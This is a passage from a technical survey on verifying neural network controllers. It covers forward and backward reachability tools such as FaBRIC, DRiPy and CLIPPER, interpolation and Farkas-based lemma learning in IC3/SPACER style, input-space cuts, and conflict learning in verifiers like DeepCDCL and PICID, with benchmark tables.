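FaBRIC can also prove that every run reaches a goal. The proof requires an inner approximation of the states that must reach the goal in B steps, and the whole forward set at step F has to lie inside that approximation. Suppose the goal in the worked example is [0, 0.1]. All states in [0, 0.4] reach it in two steps. Two forward steps from [0, 1] lead to [0, 0.25], which lies inside [0, 0.4], so every run is in the goal at step 4.

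### Outer sets for nonlinear plants

FaBRIC computes its outer sets with DRiPy, which extends DRIP to nonlinear plants. DRiPy encloses each nonlinear function in the plant between a lower and an upper surface. Each surface consists of flat pieces joined at the points of a grid, so a mixed-integer program can describe the surfaces and the ReLU network together. One backward step proceeds as follows:

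1. Build the program for the current domain and require the next state to lie in the target.
2. Find the lowest and highest value that the program allows for each state variable. These values form a box that contains every predecessor in the domain.
3. Make this box the new domain and repeat. Stop after a fixed number of passes or when a pass barely reduces the volume.

Repetition helps because the plant's surfaces fit more closely on a smaller domain. Unlike the earlier method of Rober and colleagues, DRiPy doesn't need the actuator's limits in advance.

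To go back several steps, DRiPy can use each box as the next target, but this replaces every intermediate set with a box. It can also put several copies of the plant and the network into one program, so that only the earliest set becomes a box. Akinwande and colleagues tested this second option over five backward steps on three systems. TORA, a cart stabilised by a rotating actuator, has four state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Unicycle, the simplified car, has four state variables and a controller with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Attitude, a rotating aircraft, has six state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Controllers trained with half and twice as many neurons per layer gave mostly similar results.

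The table gives the volume of the outer set for the middle-sized controllers, with the running time in brackets. HyBReach-MILP is Rober and colleagues' method for nonlinear plants.

| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one pass | DRiPy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.157 (2.6 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| Unicycle | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Attitude | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

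After repeated passes, DRiPy's sets were more than 40 times smaller than those of the baseline, HyBReach-MILP, on Unicycle and more than 2,900 times smaller on Attitude, where the baseline's set filled about 63% of the operating domain. Part of the difference came from the 900-second limit on each solver call, because HyBReach-MILP often reached it and had to return a looser bound. On TORA, where time was not a problem, HyBReach-MILP's more detailed description of the plant gave a slightly smaller set than a single DRiPy pass.

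### Inner sets from forward checks

For goals, FaBRIC searches the outer set for a large box from which every run must enter the target. It tests a candidate box by computing an outer approximation of the box's image. If that approximation lies entirely in the target, every state in the box must reach the target. This test does not require running the network backward.

Akinwande and colleagues propose three ways to choose the box. The windy version of the worked example shows how they differ. If the target is x ≥ 3, the outer set is [2.6, 3], and the set of states that must reach it is [2.733, 3].

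- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each state variable, until the forward check succeeds. The centre of [2.6, 3] is 2.8, so the result is [2.733, 2.867], half of the correct set.
- CRISP draws samples from the outer set and keeps those whose next states all lie in the target. It then finds the largest box within the convex hull of these samples. With many samples, this comes close to [2.733, 3].
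- CLEAN finds the largest box that contains no failing sample. It can deal with sets that have holes, but it has to solve a mixed-integer program with extra binary variables for each failing sample.

CRISP and CLEAN build boxes from finitely many samples, so the boxes may be too large. If the highest failing sample were 2.72, CLEAN would propose a box starting just above it, and the forward check would reject it. After a rejection, the algorithm draws new samples inside the box and tries again, up to ten times in the experiments. The January outline described early versions of all three methods but reported no results.

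The next table gives the volumes of the inner sets five steps back from the goal, again for the middle-sized controllers. Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own version of BURNS for the comparison.

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.000635 (33 s) | 0.0000185 (7 s) | 0.000382 (9 s) | 0.0000024 (7 s) |
| Unicycle | None (1,524 s) | 0.0059 (126 s) | 0.0343 (117 s) | 0.0147 (36 s) |
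| Attitude | Failed | 0.00013 (18,528 s) | 0.00067 (5,724 s) | 0.00045 (14,280 s) |

BURNS found the largest set on TORA but no usable set on the other two systems. It samples the whole domain, and on Attitude it found hardly any suitable states even with 50 million samples, the most that fitted in memory. The new methods sample the outer set, which is much smaller, but their boxes are still small. The goal has volume 1 on both Unicycle and Attitude, and CRISP's boxes have about 3% of that volume on Unicycle and 0.07% on Attitude.

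These methods could also widen a predecessor in a SPACER-style search, but they look for the largest box anywhere in the outer set, and that box may not contain the state the solver found. This would be easy to change in CRISP, because requiring the box to contain a particular state adds only linear constraints to an already convex optimisation problem. The result would still depend on the samples, so it would not be a finite projection.

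### Where the combination saves time

FaBRIC's forward half uses OvertPoly, an earlier verifier that also encodes the plant and network as mixed-integer programs. Akinwande and colleagues compared the combination with OvertPoly alone. The times below are in seconds and are for the middle-sized controllers.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
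| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 260 | 261 |
| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 |

On the largest Unicycle controller, the time fell from 2,928 seconds to 409 for the avoid property and 385 for the reach property, a speed-up of more than seven times. But one forward run can prove both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each. Using FaBRIC's combined time for both properties, the speed-up on Unicycle is between 2.2 and 3.7 times. On Attitude, FaBRIC's combined time is about twice that of forward analysis. TORA is so easy that the backward analysis only adds work.

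In all three tests, at least three quarters of the steps were forward. Akinwande and colleagues expect backward steps to need more computation because the backward problem contains the forward one. The backward program describes the same plant and network, but the current state can lie anywhere in a large domain instead of in a small reachable set. DRiPy also solves this program repeatedly, and inner sets need forward checks too. For the smallest Unicycle controller, DRiPy took 1,898 seconds to compute five backward steps, while OvertPoly took 1,303 seconds to compute all 50 forward steps.

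For Attitude, by contrast, five backward steps with DRiPy took 1,060 seconds, while ten forward steps took 5,823. Finding inner sets with CRISP over five steps took 5,724 seconds. These times fit the mixed result, since proving the avoid property requires only outer sets, while proving the reach property requires inner ones.

It is less clear why replacing only three of Unicycle's 50 steps saves so much time. FaBRIC's forward analysis covers the first 40 steps in blocks of ten and the next seven in a shorter block. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a block, so shortening the last block may account for much of the saving. Akinwande and colleagues chose F and B by hand and left automatic selection to future work. The choice can also determine whether the method finds a proof, since any split with six or more forward steps would fail in the eight-step example above.

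### A faster forward method

In September 2026, CLIPPER achieved much faster forward analysis than OvertPoly. On a Unicycle problem with 50 steps and 500 neurons, it took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 for OvertPoly. On a TORA problem, it took 0.7 seconds, compared with 562. Akinwande and colleagues did not compare CLIPPER with FaBRIC, whose experiments used different controllers and specifications, so the two tools' times are not directly comparable. Still, the 50-fold speed-up from better forward analysis is far larger than the speed-up FaBRIC gained by adding backward analysis. CORA took only 13 seconds on the same Unicycle problem. It represents reachable sets as zonotopes, which fit a rotating set better than CLIPPER's boxes.

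CLIPPER unrolls the closed loop over all its steps and places linear bounds on both the plant and the network. For a nonlinear plant function, it starts from a grid of lower and upper values, as DRiPy does. It picks a slope for the lower bound and shifts the plane down until it lies below all the lower values. The upper bound works the same way. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can tune these slopes just as verifiers tune the slopes for ReLUs.

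CLIPPER chooses its next split by using the gradient of the bound to estimate which split would help most. In a test limited to 96 cases, allowing splits at intermediate steps made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states, but increased the running time by 15% to 25%.

CLIPPER already combines the two directions to some extent. A first pass goes forward in time and computes a box of possible states for each step. These boxes determine the ranges over which the linear bounds must hold. A second pass substitutes these bounds backward, step by step, from the final state to the initial states. In the worked example, the forward boxes show that the neuron is inactive at every step, so each backward substitution is exact. The condition x_T ≥ 3 becomes x_0 ≥ 3 · 2^T, which no initial state satisfies. The forward boxes limit the states that the backward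 pass has to consider, much as frames do in IC3.

### Using forward sets as domains

FaBRIC, by contrast, computes its forward and backward sets independently and compares them only at the end. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) connect the two more closely for linear plants. According to Akinwande and colleagues, this method uses forward and backward reachability to refine the domain.

The worked example shows how forward sets can help in this way. With the loose bound, the forward set first contains bad states at step 8. To check this alarm, a verifier can search backward for predecessors within each earlier forward set:

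1. The forward set at step 7 is [0, 2.94]. Only the states from 2.67 to 2.94 lead to a bad state.
2. The forward set at step 6 is [0, 2.52]. Only the states from 2.44 to 2.52 lead into the interval from 2.67 to 2.94.
3. The forward set at step 5 is [0, 2.16]. A predecessor of the interval from 2.44 to 2.52 would have to be at least 2.30, so there is none, and the alarm was false.

This search doesn't require choosing F and B in advance. It continues until it reaches the initial states or there are no more predecessors.

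### What IC3 does after each check

FaBRIC compares its forward and backward sets once, at step F. If they overlap, the overlap may contain a reachable state that leads to a bad one, or it may be an effect of the approximations. FaBRIC has no procedure for determining which. The user can tighten the approximations or choose another split, but the failed comparison adds no constraint to the sets in either direction.

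IC3 would treat such an overlap as a new obligation. In the worked example, with six forward and two backward steps, the overlap at step 6 runs from 2.44 to 2.52. IC3 would check whether any state in the forward set at step 5 can reach this overlap in one step. None can, because the highest state there, 2.16, moves only to 2.24. IC3 would then add a lemma such as x ≤ 2.3 to every frame up to the sixth.

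The domain search above also finds that the overlap is unreachable, but it leaves the forward sets unchanged. When the verifier extends the horizon to step 9, it starts from the same loose limit of 3.43 at step 8 and has to refute a new alarm. With the lemma, the forward analysis would continue from 2.3 instead of 2.52 at step 6. IC3 could also use the inductive lemma x ≤ 1.5 here, which would prevent all further alarms.

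CLIPPER makes many more checks than FaBRIC but, like FaBRIC, doesn't learn lemmas from them. Once it proves a case safe, it removes that case from its list. The proof may rest on a fact that would also settle hundreds of the remaining cases, but CLIPPER computes the bounds for each of them separately.

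## Learning half-spaces that rule out bad states

When IC3 proves that no step leads into an obligation, it keeps a lemma, whereas CLIPPER and FaBRIC keep only the result. To learn lemmas, a numerical verifier would have to use its proof to derive an inequality that every possible next state satisfies and no state in the obligation satisfies. Linear programming solvers already compute the numbers needed for this whenever they find that a system of inequalities has no solution.

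### Multipliers that prove a separation

Suppose that no point satisfies all the linear inequalities t_1 ≤ 0, ..., t_m ≤ 0. Then, by Farkas' lemma, there are nonnegative multipliers λ_1, ..., λ_m for which λ_1t_1 + ... + λ_mt_m is a positive constant. These multipliers prove that the system has no solution, because at a solution the sum would be zero or negative.

To obtain a lemma, the solver divides the inequalities into two groups. Group A describes the previous frame and one step of the system, and group B describes the obligation. Let S_A and S_B be the parts of the weighted sum that come from each group, so that S_A + S_B equals a positive constant κ. Rümmer proves that S_A ≤ 0 is then an interpolant:

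- Every state that one step can reach from the frame satisfies S_A ≤ 0, because S_A adds up terms that are all zero or negative there.
- Every state in the obligation has S_B ≤ 0. It therefore has S_A ≥ κ and violates the inequality.
- S_A mentions only the next state. Group B does not contain the current state, so S_B could not cancel it, and the total would not be constant.

In the worked example, let the previous frame be the initial set [0, 1], where the neuron is inactive, and let the obligation be x' ≥ 3.

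| Inequality | Group | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −x ≤ 0 | A | 0 |
| x − 1 ≤ 0 | A | 1/2 |
| x' − x/2 ≤ 0 | A | 1 |
| x/2 − x' ≤ 0 | A | 0 |
| 3 − x' ≤ 0 | B | 1 |

The weighted sum is 5/2, of which group A contributes x' − 1/2. The resulting half-space is x' ≤ 1/2. A lemma must also hold for the initial states, and the same calculation for them gives x ≤ 1. The weaker bound, x ≤ 1, covers both sets and happens to be inductive.

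An inequality with multiplier zero adds nothing to the sum, so the proof remains valid without it. The inequalities with positive multipliers therefore form an unsatisfiable core, which the solver gets without further calls. For the single state 2.8, for example, the solver can drop x' ≤ 2.8 because its multiplier is zero.

Adding all the constraints into one inequality can also lose information. In the program by V K and colleagues, where a and b start at 0, the multipliers combine a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 into a + b ≥ 0. This lemma is not inductive, and the later ones fail in the same way. But a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 each contain only variables allowed in a lemma, so the solver can keep them separate. Together they are the inductive invariant that SPACER failed to find.

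### Each linear region gives its own half-space

With a neural network, each combination of neuron statuses gives a different list of linear inequalities for group A. Suppose the frame is [0, 1.5]. On the part up to 1, the neuron is inactive and the multipliers give x' ≤ 1/2. On the rest, it is active and they give x' ≤ 5/4. Rümmer states that if two such cases have interpolants I and J, the combined interpolant is "I or J" when the cases belong to group A and "I and J" when they belong to group B.

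Here the network belongs to A, so the lemma is "x' ≤ 1/2 or x' ≤ 5/4", which simplifies to x' ≤ 5/4. In higher dimensions, the lemma does not simplify this way when the half-spaces face in different directions. It is then a union of half-spaces and excludes only the states outside all of them. Each additional linear region can shrink the excluded set, and a frame may contain hundreds of thousands of these regions.

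A single half-space that separates the image from the obligation would be much more useful, but it may not exist. A half-space is convex, so if it contains every piece of the image, it also contains their convex hull. This hull must therefore contain no state in the obligation. That condition is also sufficient if the obligation is a single polytope and the image consists of finitely many bounded polytopes. If the obligation has several pieces, its convex hull must also be disjoint from the image's hull. For a lemma, the hull must be taken over the initial states as well as the image. The condition fails for the ground robot whose two paths pass on either side of an obstacle.

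Albarghouthi and McMillan (2013), in *Beautiful Interpolants*, find a common half-space with one linear program. The unknowns are the direction d, the offset k and a separate row of multipliers for every polytope. For each polytope Px ≤ p in group A, the program requires

λ ≥ 0, λP = d and λp ≤ k,

which guarantees that d·x ≤ k throughout the polytope. Similar constraints guarantee that d·x > k on every polytope in group B. All the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so the program either finds a separating half-space or proves that there is none.

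Their example has three polytopes in group A that form a staircase. The first is x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3, the second is 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2, and the third is 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 1. Group B contains two polytopes, x ≥ 2 with y ≥ 3, and x ≥ 3 with 2 ≤ y ≤ 3. An ordinary solver that considered one pair of polytopes at a time returned a nested formula with eight inequalities. The half-space x + y ≤ 4 also separates the groups, because x + y is at most 4 everywhere in A and at least 5 everywhere in B.

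The method adds polytopes as needed instead of listing them all in advance. It starts with one from each group, finds a half-space that separates them and uses a solver to check whether any state is on the wrong side. If one is, the method adds the polytope containing that state and tries again. When one half-space is no longer enough, it splits the polytopes into clusters and separates each pair of clusters. Albarghouthi and McMillan choose the clusters heuristically, because finding the smallest number of half-spaces is NP-complete.

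Their tool verified all 30 C programs in a test set that requires non-trivial numerical invariants, while four configurations of other tools each verified between 17 and 21. A separate test used two groups of 1,024 cases that a simple equation could separate. The solver Z3 took 160 seconds to prove that the groups contradict each other, and the new method took 1.4 seconds. This speed advantage disappears when there are few cases. On a program with few execution paths, the method reduced one interpolant from 447 symbols to 2, but took 7.3 seconds instead of 0.5.

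A network has many cases, so it could benefit from this approach. Most of the computation would go into checking whether any state is on the wrong side of a half-space, since that is a verification problem for the whole network.

### Interpolating one layer at a time

Dathathri, Gao and Murray, in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (2019), reduce the size of these verification problems by treating each layer separately. Given a set of outputs, they compute a simple outer approximation of its preimage:

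1. Draw sample inputs whose outputs lie outside the target set, and record the values that they produce at every layer.
2. Start at the last layer, with the target set as the current region.
3. Find an interpolant that contains every input the layer maps into the current region, but none of the recorded values.
4. Make this interpolant the current region, and repeat the third step for the layer before it until the region describes the network's inputs.

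Dathathri and colleagues use Albarghouthi and McMillan's method for the third step, and a neural network verifier checks that the interpolant contains the whole preimage. They also cluster points by similarity of neuron status. The final region is a union of polytopes that contains the whole preimage and none of the samples. Applying the procedure to all outputs outside the target and negating the result gives an inner approximation instead.

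Their smallest test used a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons that classifies points by quadrant. For the third quadrant, the outer approximation consisted of five polytopes and the inner one of two. For a larger version with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, they used both approximations to test whether moving each of 50 points by up to a given distance could change its classification. This gave an answer for 49 of the points in 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to compute the approximations.

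They also applied the method to a cart-and-pole controller with two hidden layers, which pushes the cart left or right. Each action's outer approximation was a union of only two half-spaces and took less than five minutes to compute. A controller that used the approximation for "left" instead of the network still scored a perfect 200. With the approximations, a solver proved in 0.12 seconds that the pole's angular speed stays below 0.5 for one step if all four state variables start within 0.1 of zero. When they lowered the limit to 0.3, the solver found a state from which the angular speed reaches 0.31.

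The running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with their width, which is a serious limitation for controllers with layers of 64 neurons or more. SPACER would benefit little from the almost linear scaling with depth because it only analyses one step at a time.

The samples could still prevent some false alarms. A verifier could simulate runs and use the harmless states it finds as samples, which would keep them out of the outer set of predecessors. In the worked example, the initial state 1.9 caused a false alarm. With 1.9 as a sample, the interpolant would have to exclude it. Harmless states that the simulations missed could still cause false alarms.

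### Interpolating over the whole network

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) uses interpolation to explain a classifier's decisions. The explanation for an input is a region that contains it and in which every input is certain to receive the same class. Group A contains only the original input, while group B contains the network and the condition that it assigns a different class. The two groups contradict each other, so an interpolant between them is such a region.

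In a closed loop, the same construction would widen a predecessor. Let group A be the state 2.8, and let group B require the next state to be below 3. If the neuron is inactive, B requires x ≤ 1, and the largest half-space that contradicts this is x > 1. If the neuron is active, B requires 3x/2 − 1 < 3, and the largest contradicting half-space is x ≥ 8/3. The network is now in group B, so x must lie in both half-spaces, which gives x ≥ 8/3. Model-based projection gives the same result.

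Labbaf and colleagues compared interpolation algorithms, some of which place the boundary nearer to A and others nearer to B. The next table shows per-input averages for an algorithm that places the boundary near B and still produces convex regions.

| Classifier | Inputs | Neurons in hidden layers | Inequalities | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 46 | 0.30 |
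| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10.4 |

The number of inequalities is close to one per neuron plus one per competing class (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests that the regions usually stay within one linear region of the network. If so, interpolation has the same limitation as projection.

Removing inequalities that the guarantee doesn't need can extend a region across neuron boundaries, just as IC3 widens a lemma by dropping literals. For the heart attack classifier, Labbaf and colleagues reduced the average number of inequalities from 51 to 3.8 with an algorithm that places the boundary nearer to A, but the average time rose from 0.04 to 16.8 seconds. On the other two classifiers, this exhaustive removal exceeded the two-hour limit for the whole set of inputs.

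The choice of algorithm also matters. The variant that keeps inequalities separate, which would have solved the program with a and b, left every input variable fixed at its original value. The variant with the weakest interpolants returned formulas averaging 67,331 inequalities for the digit classifier.

An earlier approach widens the allowed interval for one input variable at a time. On the heart attack classifier, it took about 40 solver calls and 0.53 seconds, while interpolation took one call and 0.04 seconds. Neither method's regions consistently contained the other's. Labbaf and colleagues also compared their tool with VeriX, which makes one verification query per input variable. VeriX's running time rose steeply with the number of inputs, while their tool's stayed fairly stable. But with more layers, their tool's running time grew faster, probably because its solver has no optimisations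 for neural networks.

These times are a poor guide to how long learning a lemma would take. A single input determines whether each neuron is active or inactive, so the solver has little left to search. To exclude an obligation, the solver has to consider every state in a frame, and many neurons can be either active or inactive.

### Finding the offset with a numerical verifier

A numerical verifier can avoid interpolation if it already has a direction d for the half-space. It computes an upper bound on d·x' over all steps from the previous frame. Let m be the larger of this bound and the maximum of d·x over the initial states, and let b be the minimum of d·x over the obligation. If m < b, then d·x ≤ c is a valid lemma for any c with m ≤ c < b. For [0, 1] and the obligation x ≥ 3, the upper bound on the next state is 1/2 and the largest initial state is 1, so any c with 1 ≤ c < 3 works.

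Only values of c from 1 to 2 give an inductive lemma. To find one, the verifier has to test particular values, assuming d·x ≤ c before the step and checking whether d·x' ≤ c holds afterwards. If it starts halfway between 1 and 3, it tests x ≤ 2 and succeeds on the first attempt. In general it may need several attempts, each a verification query over a different region. At one second each, the tens of thousands of queries in a typical IC3 run would take hours.

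Reusing bounds from an earlier query saves time, but it can make the check fail. Suppose the frame is [0, 3] and the candidate lemma is x ≤ 1. The verifier has already computed x' ≤ 7x/6 on the whole frame. For x ≤ 1, this gives x' ≤ 7/6, which is too weak to prove x' ≤ 1. Recomputing the relaxation on [0, 1] shows that the neuron is inactive and that x' is at most 1/2, so the check succeeds.

The old bound cannot prove any lemma x ≤ c with c above 0, because 7c/6 is always greater than c. On [0, c], with c between 1 and 3, the recomputed bound is

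x' ≤ x/2 + (c − 1)x/c.

At x = c this equals 3c/2 − 1, the next state from c, so recomputing the bounds proves every inductive lemma of this form.

### Bounds that hold only locally

Using a bound outside the region where the verifier computed it is worse than using a loose bound, because the result may be false. On [0, 1] the relaxation gives x' = x/2. If the verifier used this formula everywhere, it would conclude that the next state is at most 1 for every x up to 2, but 1.9 moves to 1.85.

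This also affects the rule about multipliers of zero. One example is the claim that the state never rises in one step from [0, 1]. On this interval x' = x/2, so the change x' − x is −x/2, which cannot be positive when x ≥ 0. The proof uses x ≥ 0 and gives x ≤ 1 a multiplier of zero. Dropping x ≤ 1 would extend the claim to all x ≥ 0, which is false because 2.2 moves to 2.3. The proof still depends on x ≤ 1 because, before the linear program began, the verifier used that bound to show that the neuron is inactive.

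An exact solver would not make this mistake, because it also has to refute the case in which the neuron is active. In that case, a rising state requires x/2 − 1 > 0, so x > 2. This contradicts x ≤ 1, which therefore has a positive multiplier. A verifier that uses relaxations can safely drop an inequality only if its multiplier is zero and no neuron bound in the proof depends on it. Otherwise it has to compute new bounds on the larger region and check the claim again.

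For SPACER, this means bounds can be reused in only one direction. When the algorithm adds lemmas to a frame, the frame shrinks and its old bounds remain valid, though they may be looser than necessary. When it pushes a lemma from F_i to F_{i+1}, it has to check steps from F_i, which is larger than F_{i−1}, so bounds computed only for F_{i−1} may be false. Lemmas don't have this limitation because they describe the states in a frame and do not approximate the network.

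### Updating the bounds at lower cost

Existing branch-and-bound verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons once and then improve only the bounds on the output, because recomputing the hidden bounds takes too long (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025). For a network with layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds for each case. Their method, *Clip-and-Verify*, instead tightens the existing bounds with linear constraints, which a candidate lemma could also provide.

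The cheaper version shrinks the box of inputs to the smallest box that contains every state satisfying the constraint. It then evaluates the stored linear bounds for each neuron on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds for the same network. A lemma in a slanted direction may hardly shrink the box, however. The more precise version bounds each neuron directly under the constraint. If a·x + e is a stored lower bound on the neuron's input and the constraint is g·x + h ≤ 0, it calculates

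maximise over β ≥ 0 the minimum over x in the box of a·x + e + β(g·x + h).

The number β acts as a Farkas multiplier. With one unknown, the maximum must occur at β = 0 or at a value of β where an input's coefficient becomes zero, so the algorithm can find it by sorting these values. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations.

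In the worked example, the stored bound on the neuron's input is x − 1. Using the candidate lemma x ≤ 1 as the constraint lowers the bound's maximum from 2 to 0. The neuron is then inactive, and the next state is at most 1/2. The verifier obtains the proof without recomputing the bounds from the start.

Zhou and colleagues obtain their constraints from the verifier's own output bounds. On [0, 3], for example, the upper bound 7x/6 on x' proves that x' < 3 when x < 18/7, but not on the whole interval. Verifiers normally discard this partial result and split the entire box. Their method removes the proved part and continues only with the rest. It thus learns a half-space from each incomplete proof, valid only within the current box.

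On the ACAS Xu networks, the more precise version reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a benchmark from computer systems research, it halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long.

The greatest improvement was on control problems that require proving that the state stays within a given region, much like checking an inductive lemma. For a two-dimensional quadrotor model, α,β-CROWN alone did not finish within three days. The less precise version took 58 hours, while the more precise one took 22 hours and examined 1.1 billion cases. Only the more precise version solved the same problem with a larger region, in 29 hours. A search that needed thousands of such checks would be impractical, so a SPACER-style method would need far easier checks.

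### Choosing the direction

The worked example has only one state variable, so each half-space is just an upper or lower bound on that variable. With more variables, whether a proof exists can depend on the directions chosen for the half-spaces. The simplest choices are the directions of the coordinate axes, which give lemmas that bound one variable at a time, or the directions perpendicular to the obligation's faces. Neither takes account of how the network behaves between the frame and the obligation.

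Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, take directions from the neurons. They use them to split verification problems into cases, not to learn lemmas, but their example shows why the direction matters. A small network computes max(x, y) for x and y between 0 and 1 as

x + max(0, y − x).

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. On the whole square, the neuron's input y − x ranges from −1 to 1, and the chord bounds the output above by (x + y + 1)/2. This bound is 3/2 at the corner x = y = 1, so the proof fails.

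Splitting the square parallel to its axes never completes the proof. However often the verifier splits, some box still contains the corner (1, 1). If that box has width w and height v, the neuron's input ranges from −v to w, and the upper bound at the corner is

1 + wv/(w + v).

This approaches 1 as the box shrinks but always stays above it. (Finitely many splits would prove a weaker limit, such as 1.01.) A single cut along the diagonal y = x solves the problem, because the output is y on the side where the neuron is active and x on the side where it is inactive, and neither can exceed 1.

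Bound propagation usually works on boxes, but cutting a square along its diagonal gives triangles. Hjort and Rezine therefore rotate the coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut. In the example, the rotated box extends beyond the original square, and the output bound is still 3/2. But the first pass shows that the neuron is active. Their tool, DCut, uses this fact in a second pass in the original coordinates, which gives a bound of 1.

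For a neuron in a later layer, the boundary between active and inactive is usually bent. DCut replaces it with the linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. This creates up to three cases:

- The lower bound is at least zero, so the neuron is active.
- The upper bound is at most zero, so the neuron is inactive.
- Zero lies between the bounds, so the status remains unknown.

DCut solves linear programs to find the range of the new coordinates in each case. These programs contain only the network's inputs and the cuts made so far, so they stay small even when the network is large.

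Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that splits boxes along one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut analysed fewer cases in 93.5% of the problems. In one problem it needed 17,532 verified cases, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal, and in another it needed 64, compared with about 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the problems, because each cut requires solving linear programs. DCut finished in less than 10 seconds in 90.6% of the problems, and the longest took 146 seconds.

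The cuts also did not always reduce the number of successive splits. DCut's verified cases had a lower average depth than ReluVal's in only 45.8% of the problems. Hjort and Rezine suggest that their rule for choosing neurons may be partly responsible. Each cut is certain to settle at most one neuron, and DCut is not guaranteed to terminate. They did not compare DCut with α,β-CROWN, whose tuned bounds might provide better cuts.

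The same neuron bounds could suggest directions for lemmas. In the worked example, the neuron changes status at x = 1, and x ≤ 1 is an inductive lemma. This is partly luck, because a neuron's boundary need not be related to the states that runs can reach. When a verifier splits a problem, a poor cut only adds time, because the verifier still examines both sides. A lemma, however, must keep all the reachable states on one side and the obligation on the other, and in a poor direction no offset can do both.

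## Reusing conflicts between neuron statuses

A half-space lemma depends on a good choice of direction. Verifiers that split on neurons can learn from a completed case without choosing a direction, by recording conflicts. A conflict is a set of active or inactive neuron statuses that cannot hold together with a violation of the property, for any input in the region under analysis. In a SPACER-style query, a violation is a step into the obligation q, so a conflict shows that certain linear regions contain no predecessors of q within the frame. This shortens the solver's search for a step, but the algorithm still needs lemmas because a conflict does not show that any state is unreachable.

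### Dropping unnecessary choices

Suppose three copies of the worked example run side by side, with states x, y and z between 0 and 3 and neurons a, b and c. The claim that x and y together fall by at most 1.2 in one step is true, because each falls by at most 0.5. But with zero as the lower line for every ReLU, a verifier can only bound each fall by 1.5 until it fixes the status of a (for x) or b (for y). Fixing one of these neurons lowers the bound on the total fall from 3 to 2, and fixing both lowers it to 1, which proves the claim for that combination of statuses.

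If the verifier splits on c first, it has to examine four cases with c active and four with c inactive. After the first case, it could record the conflict {a active, b active, c active}, but this would rule out no other case, because every other case differs from the first in at least one status. Since c has no effect on the claim, the verifier can shorten the conflict to {a active, b active}, which also covers a case with c inactive. After four cases, the shortened conflicts cover every combination of a and b, and the search can stop. If the verifier had first split on ten irrelevant neurons, shortening the conflicts would have reduced the number of cases from 4,096 to 4.

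The verifier turns a conflict into a clause by negating each choice and joining the results with "or". Here the clause is "a is inactive or b is inactive". A SAT solver, which checks whether a set of clauses can all be true at once, can store and combine thousands of them. When the verifier later fixes a as active, the solver deduces that b must be inactive, without computing any bounds.

A conflict can also become a linear inequality, or cut. With the variable d from the mixed-integer description of a ReLU (1 for active, 0 for inactive), the same conflict becomes d_a + d_b ≤ 1. The general form is

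(sum of d over the active choices) − (sum of d over the inactive choices) ≤ (number of active choices) − 1.

A clause forces a neuron's status only once the verifier has fixed all the other neurons in the clause, but a cut can tighten the relaxation earlier. In the example, neuron a's output is at least x − 1 and at most 2d_a, so d_a ≥ (x − 1)/2. Similarly, d_b ≥ (y − 1)/2. The cut therefore implies x + y ≤ 4, which removes a corner of the input region before the verifier has fixed either neuron.

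### How verifiers shorten conflicts

*DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear programming to find which choices make a case infeasible. For each infeasible case, the verifier lets the solver violate every choice by some amount and minimises the total violation. It then enforces the most violated choice, and repeats this until the enforced choices alone are infeasible. Those choices form the conflict. This procedure is slow, so DeepCDCL runs it in separate threads while other threads continue the search.

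On the ACAS Xu networks, DeepCDCL proved 47 more properties than Marabou, the verifier it builds on, and found violations in two more problems. In one search on a network that recognises handwritten digits, it explored 17 search-tree states, while Marabou explored 179. On the digit networks overall, it proved four more properties but found violations in six fewer problems. Liu and colleagues explain that DeepCDCL stays in one part of the search tree until it has proved that part infeasible, while Marabou's threads search more widely. DeepCDCL also splits the input region and simplifies Marabou's data structures, so learned conflicts may account for only part of its speed-up.

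The Farkas multipliers that prove a case infeasible can supply a shorter conflict directly. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the choices that the proof uses. If the proof relies on a neuron bound derived earlier, PICID traces that bound back to the choices behind it. On ACAS Xu, PICID proved 95 properties, compared with 82 for Marabou when it produced proofs in the same format. On the properties that every tool in the comparison proved, PICID took 226 seconds on average and Marabou took 522. NeuralSAT, another verifier that learns conflicts, proved 135 properties. Isac and colleagues attribute this to bounding methods that PICID does not use.

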